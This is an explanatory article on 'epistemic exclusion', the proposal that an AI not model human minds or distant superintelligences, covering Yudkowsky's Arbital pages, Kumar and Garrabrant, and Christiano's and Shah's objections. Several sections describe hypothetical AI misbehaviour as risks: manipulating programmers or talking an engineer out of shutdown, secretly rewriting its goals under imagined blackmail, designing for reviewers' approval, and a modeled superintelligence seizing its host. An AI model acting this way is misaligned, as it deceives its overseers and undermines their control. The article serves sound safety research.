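# Epistemic exclusion: the idea of keeping an AI from thinking about certain topics

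## What is an epistemic exclusion, and where does the idea come from?

An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical limit on an artificial intelligence that stops it from modeling some part of reality, or lets it model that part only crudely. The limit applies to what the system works out internally, rather than to what it says or does. Writers on AI safety have discussed it mainly for two subjects that a very capable AI might do better not to model: the inner workings of human minds, and superintelligent AIs that may exist elsewhere in the universe.

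The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published it on Arbital, a website he had proposed in 2014 as a kind of successor to Wikipedia. According to the site's programmer in *Arbital postmortem*, a private version opened to MIRI at the end of 2015, and for months Yudkowsky was almost its only serious user. The project ended in 2017. The team behind the discussion forum LessWrong later took over Arbital's public pages and announced the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025).

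### The definition

Yudkowsky's three-paragraph *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) describes a limit under which an AI does not model "some particular part of physical or mathematical reality", or models it only with a restricted class of models. He adds that the AI, if reflectively stable, would not want to model it either.

Here, modeling something means representing it in a way that yields predictions about it. The excluded part can be physical or mathematical. Yudkowsky's examples are the contents of a basement and whether 333 is a prime number. The mathematical example shows that exclusion can require more than withholding data, since any AI that can do arithmetic already has the rules it needs to work out the answer.

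The second clause allows a weaker version. A model class is the set of hypotheses, or kinds of model, that an AI may use to predict something. Suppose an AI has to predict how many people will board a train each morning. A narrow class might contain only averages by hour and weekday. A wider one would add models of the individual passengers, with their plans, habits and worries. Because the wider class includes every model in the narrow one, its best model predicts at least as well, and usually better when the subject is people. The definition requires the restricted class to rule out the greatest possible accuracy. More observations will bring the AI closer to the best model in the narrow class, but they can't give it the accuracy of the best model in the wider one.

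According to LessWrong's *Reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only build one that thinks the same way in that respect. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable in this sense, because it would only ever build other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected result is good enough, is not stable. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might as readily approve of building a maximizer, since the maximizer's results would be good enough too. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes the designer's problem as finding mechanisms "that the AI would not disable if given the option".

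An AI whose only aim is to predict accurately would have reason to remove an epistemic exclusion, because the blind spot causes errors and a successor without it would predict better. So the exclusion has to shape what the AI itself would choose. This is what "not want to model" means, whether or not the system has feelings about the subject. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to do this in any reflectively stable way, though he allowed that imperfect exclusion could be enough for most practical uses.

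He did not compare the idea with similar limits, though it is easily confused with them. An AI that simply lacks data on a subject would fill the gap at the first opportunity, whereas an AI under an epistemic exclusion could have the evidence and still not draw the conclusion. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is limited only in its answers, and it may well know the chemistry and be able to use it in all its other reasoning. Other limits apply to action. A juror whom the judge has told to disregard a confession knows about the confession and tries to reach a verdict without it. An AI could follow a similar rule and keep a detailed model of its users while never acting on it, but the rule would not help if the problem is having the model at all.

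A doctor in a double-blind drug trial comes closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The doctor could often guess from the side effects which patients are taking the drug and which the placebo, but chooses not to, because knowing would spoil the trial.

### The forerunner: nonperson predicates

The idea is at least seven years older than the definition. Yudkowsky suggested in *Nonperson Predicates* (27 December 2008) that an AI told to model the world around it might form models of people that are themselves people.

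Yudkowsky's argument starts from astronomy. Early models of the planets used cycles and epicycles and bore little resemblance to the real solar system. Accurate prediction came with the laws of gravity and more detailed calculations. Astronomers deduced Neptune from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, which required them to follow a simplified Uranus from moment to moment. The prediction worked because their model resembled the real solar system. Similarly, if an AI looks for the models that best predict what people do and say, including what they say about their own consciousness, the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. A sufficiently good model of Yudkowsky, asked whether it was conscious, would say yes for much the same reason he does.

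Yudkowsky considered the reply that such a model would contain abstractions and so could not be conscious. He answered that this would be convenient, but asked how anyone would know. He argued that an element marked "abstract" is still part of the computation, and the system of interacting parts may still be sentient. This argument assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which some of his readers disputed. He called the outcome likely but not certain.

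Yudkowsky proposed a test, called a nonperson predicate, that can err in only one direction. It returns 1 for every computation that is a person and either 0 or 1 for any other computation, so a 0 proves that the computation is not a person, but a 1 proves nothing. Designers could use several such tests together and clear a computation if any of them returned 0. The combination is safe as long as no test returns 0 for a person, and each new test can only add to the set of computations the AI may run. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick, simple test would clear most of the computations an AI needs, leaving finer tests for cases where it was actually modeling people.

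The test is attractive because it doesn't require settling what consciousness is, only recognizing some things that certainly lack it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test beyond trivial ones. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which renames the two results "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person", gives the example of a rule that clears only rocks. This rule would never make a mistake, but nobody could build a working AI out of what it cleared. Yudkowsky also expected that the pressure to model humans accurately would tend to steer an AI toward flaws in any test.

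With a good set of these tests, the 2008 proposal went on, one could remove all "model citizens", his term for beliefs that are themselves people, from the hypotheses an AI may form. This is an epistemic exclusion in everything but name. One reader, whom a later comment addresses as Michael, asked whether an AI would still be Bayesian after losing part of its hypothesis space. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule:

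P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is the hypothesis and e the new evidence. If P(h) starts at zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence, so no evidence can restore a deleted hypothesis, even if it is true. That seems to be the worry behind the question. The reply in the thread was that a reasoner with limited resources "only gets to consider an infinitesimal fraction of the hypothesis space anyway". Another comment was that one can be Bayesian with only two hypotheses, and that the better question is whether the AI will make good predictions.

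Both points are fair but incomplete. An ordinary shortage of computing power leaves out hypotheses more or less regardless of whether they are true, while this proposal would remove the ones that predict people best.

A commenter called Psy-Kosh suggested a refinement that reduces the loss. The AI would be barred from running the simulation, but it could still reason about the hypothesis mathematically, provided that this reasoning also passed the test. Yudkowsky appears to have accepted the distinction with thanks. The second clause of the 2015 definition later made a similar allowance, letting an AI keep predicting a subject as long as it uses only approved kinds of model.

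### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky envisioned using epistemic exclusions mainly in task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities). Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope and achievable with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a genie, which *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to his book, defines as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. Bostrom contrasts it with a Sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in the world in pursuit of goals that may be very long-range. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls an autonomous superintelligence the hardest class of AGI to align, since building one on purpose means trusting it over its programmers in any conflict.

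Epistemic exclusion suits a genie, or task-directed AI, better than a Sovereign. A genie only has to be powerful enough for its tasks, so its makers can accept some loss of capability. A Sovereign has to decide what is good for humanity in the long run, and it is hard to see how it could do that without understanding people fairly well.

A behaviorist genie is a task-directed AI that may model minds only with an approved, limited class of models. Arbital compares it to a follower of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, from the days when scientists lost standing by talking about what went on inside people's heads. The comparison is loose, because Skinner's school had a view about how to do psychology, while the genie would be unable or unwilling to do much psychology at all. It could still understand materials and machines in depth, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology. Its makers would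 hope that restricting how it models minds would avoid mindcrime (Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's own computations), manipulation of the programmers, and trouble from modeling distant superintelligences.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* sketches two broad designs. In one, the AI has a clean architecture and may modify itself. It detects when a modeling problem threatens to turn into a problem about minds, and routes that problem to a special set of allowed models. The sketch comes with a list of things that its builders might need:

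| Component | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| A nonperson predicate for hypotheses | Screen every hypothesis the AI could form, resist loopholes, and still clear enough harmless ones |
| A nonperson predicate for the AI's own code | Do the same for every possible self-modification and subprogram, clearing enough to make up the whole AI |
| An approved class of human models, with a detector | Contain only models that are clearly not sapient, and notice each time the AI tries to model a human |
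| A detector for distant civilizations | Shut down any attempt to model them, or remove the incentive to try |
| Reflectively stable support | Keep whichever of these limits the builders choose in place as the AI changes itself |

The human detector looks like the worst of these because it has to catch attempts to model anything that people partly affect, which on Earth would include prices, traffic and most written text. Arbital also considers letting the AI model its programmers' intentions somewhat better, but not well enough to manipulate them psychologically. Distant civilizations may be easier to exclude. Astronomers see no aliens, so leaving them out should not disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world.

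The other design avoids much of this machinery. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that engineers build from algorithms they understand. It does not modify itself much, and it gets its advantage from something like a very large computing cluster. People watch its processes and the problems it is working on. Its builders choose its model classes, so these are limited from the start, and the remaining job is to stop it from creating models of humans elsewhere. If human monitors must approve each new subject, they can refuse to let it model distant superintelligences or study how to manipulate programmers.

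This requires a great deal of vigilance. Arbital describes a scenario in which the AI tries to open a new area of human modeling every second and a person checks each attempt by hand. The question of stability also remains. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way they naturally do it. Arbital warns that an AI might do something similar if the way it thinks is far from the way it would prefer to think. It could build the missing human model from whatever is available in its environment, without changing its own code.

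### The later version in fiction

Yudkowsky returned to the subject some years later in a work of fiction that includes an invented civilization called dath ilan. Researchers there consider it unwise to build a powerful but limited machine, which they call the Thing, but they have worked out principles to follow if they ever have to build one in a hurry. Three of the dozen or so principles bear directly on epistemic exclusion.

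Behaviorism is a shorter name for the old idea that the Thing shall not model other minds in accurate, predictive detail. For example, the Thing might start to suspect that it is inside a box made by hostile aliens, who will punish it unless it slants its work to influence its operators. Several other principles should each block this line of thought independently. Not modeling minds at all is the broadest remedy, but the researchers still plan for the possibility that they will fail to achieve it.

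Domaining goes further than anything in the 2015 definition. The Thing should work out only what it needs to know for its task and, as far as possible, think about separate subjects separately. For instance, while it designs a molecular tool, it should not reason about its operators, even with the crude models of them it is allowed.

Whitelisting is a rule for drawing any such boundary, whether inside the machine or in the outside world. Under this rule, designers list what they permit and close off everything else, rather than list what they forbid.

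The story states this last rule without arguing for it, but older material offers a reason. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* summarizes an argument called "nearest unblocked strategy", which holds that a smart, goal-seeking mind forbidden to murder "will just find the next best thing that you didn't think to disallow". Similarly, one reader of Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that a blacklist of unsafe models might have to be infinite to work. The nonperson predicate and the behaviorist genie already followed a safer pattern. The predicate clears only what is certainly harmless, and the genie has an approved class of models. An exclusion that names one forbidden subject leaves the AI free to model everything else, whereas domaining permits only the subjects on a list. This makes the AI less useful, because whoever writes the list has to know in advance what the task will require, and a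 subject that nobody thought to include stays closed even when the solution lies there.

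## Why might an AI be safer if it did not think about minds?

Building a behaviorist genie means giving up much of what makes a powerful AI useful, so the gain in safety has to be large. Arbital lists four dangers that seem to come with an advanced model of minds: mindcrime, manipulation of the programmers, trouble from distant superintelligences, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further.

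### Mindcrime, manipulation and self-improvement

The worry about mindcrime grew out of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that an accurate enough model of a person may itself be a person. Arbital's *Mindcrime* adds that an AI that plans around people has to compare many things each of them might do, so it isn't limited to one model per person. If those models are conscious and either suffer or are erased once the AI has its answer, the harm could be far greater than that of every human tragedy so far. This could happen even during routine work. Understanding the instructions on a toaster oven, for example, involves working out what their writer meant, and a powerful AI might do this by modeling the writer in far more detail than the task needs.

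An efficient AI might avoid exact simulation by working with probabilities over many possible people, but Arbital doesn't take this to rule mindcrime out.

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposed a simpler remedy: give the AI preferences about its own thinking. With even a rough grasp of Yudkowsky's views, an AI could predict that he would object to a literal simulation of himself, and it could ask a person about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would need to understand people very well before it could tell which computations were mindcrime, and that it might commit a great deal of mindcrime while learning this. A behaviorist genie avoids this problem if its designers can identify harmless models of people in advance. That would be hard, because nobody has a useful nonperson predicate.

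The danger of manipulation doesn't depend on any view about consciousness. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), point out that a good psychological model of people would help an AI infer what mistakes its overseers might make, which loopholes they might miss and how they would respond to different behavior. They think a system that models humans accurately would need only a small design change to become one that manipulates people. An AI without such a model might still do harm, but it would struggle to persuade an engineer not to shut it down.

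Arbital says the restriction would make self-improvement only "somewhat less accessible", presumably because an AI that reasons poorly about minds, including its own, would know less about how to redesign itself. Limiting the AI's models of itself could also prevent another form of mindcrime. While comparing possible new versions of itself, an AI might run and erase a great many conscious ones, even if the original AI was not conscious.

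### Distant superintelligences

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes several ways an AI could cause or suffer harm just by thinking about aliens. If it models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail, it is in effect running one, and the simulated mind might find a way to take over its host. The AI might also give in to blackmail by a mind it has only imagined. For example, it might conclude that a paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI rewrote its own goals to favor paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. A detailed model of an alien civilization could also contain conscious beings, which would again risk mindcrime.

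Yudkowsky develops one further possibility at length in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers on Earth build an AI whose goals refer to the causes of what it senses. It receives keystrokes, infers that programmers typed them, and tries to do what those programmers really wanted.
2. The AI considers that a superintelligence elsewhere could simulate many copies of it. Each copy would receive the same keystrokes, and no amount of looking inward would tell the AI whether it was the original.
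3. It asks whether a superintelligence would bother. The copies are cheap compared with control over everything that an AI like this one might go on to reach, so the AI expects that the copies exist.
4. It concludes that it is probably one of them.
5. The most likely cause of the keystrokes is now the simulation. Whatever the superintelligence has put in the programmers' place is what the AI tries to obey.

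Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fourth step, but a simple calculation illustrates it. If there are N copies, and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it gives itself a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the original. With a million copies, that is about one in a million.

The third step may seem odd, because the superintelligence can neither observe the local AI nor send it anything. Yudkowsky relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning happens. The local AI goes through the same reasoning when it predicts what the superintelligence will do, so a superintelligence that follows such a theory may treat its decision to run copies as also deciding what the local AI will predict. The superintelligence would prefer not to run the copies at all,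 as long as the local AI still expected them. The immediate damage comes from the local AI's own model of the superintelligence, so an AI that formed no such model would be safe from this attack.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The local AI reasons about the causes of its experience by naturalized induction, which treats the reasoner as one more physical thing inside the world it is trying to explain, or by some similar method.
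- It believes that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- Its goals are of a kind that a change in its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect.

Designers have the most direct control over the third condition. They could give the AI a switch that acts directly on its senses, so that pressing it has an effect whatever the AI believes about who is pressing it. Yudkowsky also hoped for alarms that would go off when an AI began to imagine superintelligences imagining how to hack it.

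One commenter argued that an AI 99.999 percent sure of being in a simulation has failed to learn, because it should notice the pattern after a hundred wrong predictions based on that belief. The reply was that the belief might be true. If a superintelligence runs a million simulated copies of the AI, most of the AIs in that position are copies, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave this belief in place.

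This argument rests on a long chain of assumptions about minds that nobody has seen. Yudkowsky's case for exclusion depends less on those assumptions being likely than on the precaution having little downside, since he knew of no task that requires a genie to think about distant superintelligences. The precaution may still be hard to carry out, because a capable AI would naturally come to the subject when it considered the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe.

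### What the restriction would cost

Yudkowsky thought a behaviorist genie's understanding of materials and machines might be enough for some achievements that would change humanity's situation. He considered the design one of the few proposals that make an AI safer without making it too weak to matter.

Yudkowsky conceded that designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a genie, including corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He called the limit on understanding minds "a very severe restriction" because it rules out obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value, even when it is only following an order. Suppose a client tells an AI to clear a building site quickly. An AI with a good model of the client could work out that the client would not want the neighbor's fence flattened, but a behaviorist genie might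 need someone to think of the fence beforehand. Yudkowsky also allowed that an easier kind of genie might exist, and that there might be no class of models that is both useful and safe.

### Christiano's objections

One copy of Arbital's behaviorist genie page names Christiano as the commenter who criticized the concept. He could imagine it becoming relevant one day, but thought this too unlikely to justify working on it while more urgent problems remained.

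He said it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. That would seem to require both the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI and a very well-coordinated world, or a very well-coordinated group that had taken over the world. So far he has been right about developers. The leading models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and no developer markets them as ignorant of people.

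Christiano also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to picture designers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. That would be a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in some other way. This objection is strong for manipulation, since an AI that would manipulate its programmers if it understood them already has the wrong goals. It is weaker for mindcrime, because an AI with good intentions might harm the people inside its models without knowing they were there, unless it had the kind of preferences about its own thinking that Christiano suggested.

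Christiano was no more worried about an AI simulating a hostile superintelligence. In a comment reproduced in *distant SIs*, a copy of the Arbital page on the subject, he argued that the danger arises only if speculating about aliens is a far more effective route to powerful AI than ordinary research on Earth, which would mean that the research was going hopelessly slowly. He added that an AI with so much computing power would surely be thinking about how to think. The important question would then be whether it judged its own robustness correctly, a problem designers have to solve anyway. He also feared that raising such strange concerns with weak support would make people dismiss better-supported ones.

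Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a different case, a genie with great computing power that uses only a fraction of its abilities because its preferences are limited. If it thinks deeply about hostile superintelligences, it may come to contain something "smaller than itself but unlimited and hostile". This answers Christiano's point about slow research, because the genie is already powerful before it thinks about aliens. But the argument doesn't show that a model inside an AI could seize control of that AI. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't give the scenario priority when talking to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously.

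On the page about simulated copies, another comment calls it "pretty futile" to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. The commenter was much more optimistic about straightforward strategies for preventing the harm. This was probably Christiano too, since the next comment in the archived copy objects to the name "Christiano's hack" and to having "my name on it". LessWrong's revision history shows that Yudkowsky originally called the problem "Christiano's hack".

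The objection is serious because an AI clever enough to need the exclusion is also clever enough to think of the idea by itself. But considering an idea is much easier than modeling it in detail. A person can read about the simulated-copies argument in five minutes and still be unable to predict any specific action a superintelligence would take. An exclusion that allowed passing thoughts but blocked detailed models might still prevent the worst cases, if designers could distinguish the two.

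### Human judgment as an independent check

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument uses an imagined AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. It does not depend on aliens or conscious simulations. The AI's makers first run it in isolation on invented data, and then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and metrics in their favor. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the makers should now run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

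The reviewers can judge only whether a design looks good to them. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, how far they can trust that judgment depends partly on whether the AI used human models. If the AI knows nothing about what people approve of, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has a model of human approval, it may have designed for the reviewers' approval rather than the passengers' needs. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes for it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares by studying past tests. The higher the score, the less it shows about how well the student knows the subject.

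The effect can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the AI's designs are good and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the AI doesn't model the reviewers, a bad design gets through only by luck, say 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, an approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95 percent. Now suppose the AI knows how to make a bad design attractive, and reviewers approve 80 percent of the bad ones. The probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, so the city learns almost nothing from an approval.

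Leaving out human models doesn't fully remove the problem. If engineers reject each flawed design and rebuild the AI until one passes, they may end up selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be much weaker than in an AI that searches for approval directly.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that the risk increases when checks are less independent, but thought that this mattered far less than training the AI properly. He also pointed out that the reviewers are checking whether a design suits human preferences. An AI that reliably passes their review must have some information about those preferences, which is a kind of model of humans.

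Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns bugs. Engineers with a correct theory of safe AI might still make a mistake in the code. If the mistake reverses the sign of the AI's goal, a goal about solving puzzles is better than one about human welfare, because the opposite of what people want could be very bad. An AI that accurately represents human values and cares about them also gives other actors something to threaten. So whatever the overall chance of a catastrophe, Kumar and Garrabrant think the very worst outcomes are more likely if an AI models humans, because those outcomes depend on knowing what people care about.

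Shah accepted the point about manipulation but few of the other arguments. He did not expect anyone to build a general-purpose optimizer and then insert a formula for human values that nobody could correct. He would also rather have an AI that shares our values and can be threatened than one that doesn't share them.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case decisive, and admitted that it's unclear how to put an AI without human models to good use. Even if it could prove hard theorems or manufacture things atom by atom, someone would still have to use that ability to bring about a better future. They advised deciding early whether a design will use human models, since these are worth either doing very well or avoiding altogether. They wanted more practical work on avoiding human models because almost every concrete safety proposal at the time used them.

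### Garrabrant and Shah

In early 2021 Garrabrant wrote that the essay had probably failed to convey what he called his "true reason". He thought it very hard to separate the safe kind of reasoning about people from the dangerous kind. Explaining something clearly to people requires knowing what they believe and which examples will persuade them, and so does manipulating them. Someone inspecting an AI's internal workings might not be able to tell whether it was explaining or manipulating.

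It should be easier to tell thoughts about transistors from thoughts about people than to tell innocent thoughts about people from dangerous ones. Garrabrant's proposed boundary can exclude some good reasoning, as long as it keeps the bad reasoning out and leaves enough good reasoning inside to be useful. If an AI is supposed to think only about physics, any sign that it is thinking about its operators is a warning, and nobody has to decide whether the thought was innocent. This is a better argument for epistemic exclusion than most of the earlier ones, because it offers a way people could check that the limit was working. It assumes, however, that they can read an AI's thoughts well enough to recognize the subject.

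Garrabrant and Shah discussed a serious drawback of the idea in a conversation published in August 2021. People can train an AI by judging only its results, or they can also give feedback on how it reasons. Shah thought that feedback on reasoning could make an AI considerably safer. But it also teaches the AI about the people who give it, so designers who want to keep out models of humans may have to do without one of their best tools. Shah said he had not appreciated this link before the conversation. He guessed that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, though he admitted making up the number. It would hardly change the amount in an AI for sales or marketing, because that job is already about people.

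That comparison reflects Shah's broader view that an AI's task mostly determines how much it models people. An AI that learns to make better transistors will mainly learn about transistors, even with a human supervising it. If he is right, choosing a suitable task would already limit much of an AI's modeling of people, and there is less need for a special mechanism to exclude the topic.

Shah also thought that a plan with very little human modeling was unlikely to succeed, because it seemed much easier for an AI to learn general reasoning from people than to discover it from scratch. He could mostly accept the safety argument for an AI somewhat smarter than humans, but a vastly smarter one with goals of its own might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about the people in it. He thought the approach with human supervision was more than a hundred times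 as likely to succeed as the one with very little human modeling.

Garrabrant didn't expect his approach to work either, and he did not want to rely on it forever. He was much more pessimistic than Shah about supervising an AI that models people, so he wanted researchers to explore an option that at least had different risks. Shah would not have put resources into that option, but he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He thought this could be done largely without new technical work.

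## Why does excluded knowledge tend to come back?

An AI that thought only about physics, as Garrabrant proposed, would still work in a world full of things people had built and arranged, and could learn about people from them. Yudkowsky saw this as the obvious difficulty with epistemic exclusion. Most facts are connected to many others, so an AI that reasons well about everything else will keep arriving at the excluded subject.

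### The mathematician and the number 333

The difficulty is easiest to see in arithmetic. Yudkowsky wondered what it would take to make an excellent mathematician who has no idea whether 333 is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) and no interest in finding out.

Suppose someone asks this mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). The ordinary rules give 300 + 30 + 3, which is 333, so 333 has a divisor and is not prime. The mathematician would also have to avoid "casting out nines", the rule that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The rule works because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of 9:

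333 = 3 × (99 + 1) + 3 × (9 + 1) + 3 = 9 × 36 + (3 + 3 + 3)

The digits add up to 9, so 9 divides the whole number.

Designers could write an exception for 333 into both procedures, but other routes would remain. The factors of 666 are 2 × 3 × 3 × 37, and crossing out the 2 leaves the factors of 333. The factors of 999 give the answer just as quickly. A mathematician who knew that there are 168 primes below 1,000 could list them all and notice that 333 was missing. Each new exception also damages something useful. An AI that can't multiply 3 by 111 will get the bill wrong when a customer buys 111 items at three dollars each.

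The standard logical theory of how a rational agent changes its beliefs addresses this problem in general terms. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, one of the changes they studied is contraction, in which an agent gives up a belief without adding a new one. Removing only that belief isn't enough, since the remaining beliefs might still imply it.

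A later version of the theory, called kernel contraction, describes which other beliefs an agent must give up along with a belief p. A p-kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that together imply p. To give up p, the agent must drop at least one belief from every p-kernel. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then discovers that the book is a novel. To stop believing that Cleopatra had a child, the reader must stop believing both that she had a son and that she had a daughter, because the reader could infer the conclusion again from either belief.

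All the proofs about 333 depend on the basic rules of arithmetic. Giving up one of those rules might block every proof, but it would also damage the AI's reasoning about other numbers. If the rules count as part of logic, contraction can't remove them at all, because a logical truth follows from any set of beliefs, even an empty one.

The theory assumes an agent that believes everything its beliefs imply, which no real AI could do. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted such a set of beliefs as what someone is committed to believing, which is usually more than they actually believe. A real AI could therefore be committed to the answer about 333 without having worked it out. An epistemic exclusion would have to stop the AI from drawing that conclusion while leaving the premises available for other uses. This is easy for a number with thousands of digits, because finding its factors might take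 longer than anyone can wait, but it is harder for 333, because one short division gives the answer.

### The basement

In his other example, Yudkowsky asked how to make an AI that was very good at predicting everything else in the world but neither knew nor wanted to know what was in your basement. He expected many naive solutions to fail in the same way. Because the AI would still be trying to be as accurate as possible about everything outside the basement, it would build a substitute model, something that "wasn't technically a model of your basement" but played the same role.

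An invented example, not Yudkowsky's, shows why accuracy has this effect. Suppose the basement contains a pump that is running with probability 0.5. If it is running, the power bill is high with probability 0.9, and a hum is audible in the kitchen with probability 0.9. If it is off, each of these probabilities is 0.1. Given the pump's state, the bill and the hum are independent. The AI is allowed to see the bill and must predict the hum.

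A high bill means that the pump is running with probability 0.9. The chance of a hum is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The chance of no hum after a low bill is the same, so the AI correctly predicts whether there is a hum 82 percent of the time. Anyone who could read its working could also tell whether the pump was on with 90 percent accuracy. For its working to carry no information about the pump, the AI would have to ignore the bill, and its predictions of the hum would then be no better than tossing a coin. A compromise would be to make the evidence less reliable, for example by flipping the reading of the bill between high and low 30 percent of the time.

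| What the AI uses | Correct about the hum | Correct about the pump |
|---|---|---|
| The bill | 82% | 90% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The bill, flipped 30% of the time | 62.8% | 66% |

The two columns rise and fall together. If the AI's evidence matches the state of the pump with probability q, its chance of predicting the hum is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8q. In this example, the AI can't predict the hum better than chance without also predicting the state of the pump better than chance, because only the pump connects the hum to the bill. If the owner's habits also affected both the hum and the bill, the AI could keep some of its accuracy by learning about the owner instead of the pump.

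The AI can do all of this without a component labeled "pump". With only two clues, it could remember that high bills usually go with hums. But suppose there are twenty yes-or-no clues that all depend on the pump, such as damp patches on the lawn and complaints from the neighbors. A complete table of how often each combination occurs would need more than a million numbers. An AI that introduces one hidden yes-or-no quantity needs only 41: one for how often the answer is yes, and two for each clue. An efficient learner will tend to find the shorter description. The hidden quantity will then behave exactly like the pump, although nobody told the AI that a pump exists. An engineer who searched the system for forbidden beliefs about basements might find nothing.

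### People and aliens

Human minds influence much of what an AI on Earth observes. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal a little about the human motives behind them. For example, it is hard to specify the task of designing a transit system without describing its passengers in some way. Abstract puzzles reveal less, but they still carry information about whoever designed or chose them, especially when they are human problems in disguise.

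Kumar and Garrabrant also mention research by Shah and others on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world around them. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for instance, is some evidence that the people there take care not to knock it over. An AI could learn this without reading any human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant still expect the choice of training data to make a large difference. They think an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to form human models than one that learns from human text and video.

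Arbital treats distant aliens as easier to exclude because nobody has seen any. If nothing the AI observes depends on aliens, it can ignore them completely and still predict its observations as well as before.

This means the exclusion has little downside, but the AI could still reach the subject by reasoning. The mathematician had no observations of 333 either, but it could work out the answer from rules it used for other numbers. An AI that understands physics, evolution and how rational agents make decisions could similarly work out a fair amount about alien superintelligences. For aliens, then, the AI's general reasoning is a bigger concern than its data, and the designers can't remove that reasoning without making the AI useless.

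### Would the AI want the knowledge back?

Excluded knowledge can come back as a by-product of good reasoning about other things, but a capable AI might also go looking for it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Frank Ramsey had anticipated this idea in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

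Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an act a, which is the average value of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the agent can make an observation with possible outcomes e before it acts. Good's result is then:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

The left side describes an agent that sees the outcome and then picks the best act for it, and the right side describes one that picks a single act without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. If an AI earns one point for each correct prediction of the hum, it can expect 0.82 points from the bill alone and 0.90 if it checks the pump first, so an AI that cares only about its score has a reason to check the pump.

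Much here depends on the theorem's conditions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain that an observation is "free" only if the agent regards nothing about it as a cost, and that making the observation must not affect the events on which the success of the agent's acts depends. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, adds that the agent must be certain that it will choose well after looking and keep the same preferences.

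These conditions fail in the cases that usually motivate an epistemic exclusion. If a detailed model of a person might itself be someone who suffers, then gathering the information could cause harm that matters to an AI that cares about suffering. If a model of a hostile superintelligence might take over the AI that runs it, the AI can't be certain its preferences will stay the same. An AI that understood and shared these concerns could rationally turn down the information, but one that valued only accurate predictions would have no such reason to.

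Information can also hurt an agent when others respond to what it knows. Wheeler gives an example from the economist Martin Osborne. Two players don't know which of two equally likely situations they are in. The second player's best choice is a safe option, the first player cooperates, and each receives 2. If the second player learns which situation they are in, she will always do better by switching to a more selfish option. The first player knows this and protects himself, so her payoff falls to at most 1.5. She would do better to refuse the information, even if it were free, as long as the first player knew she had refused it.

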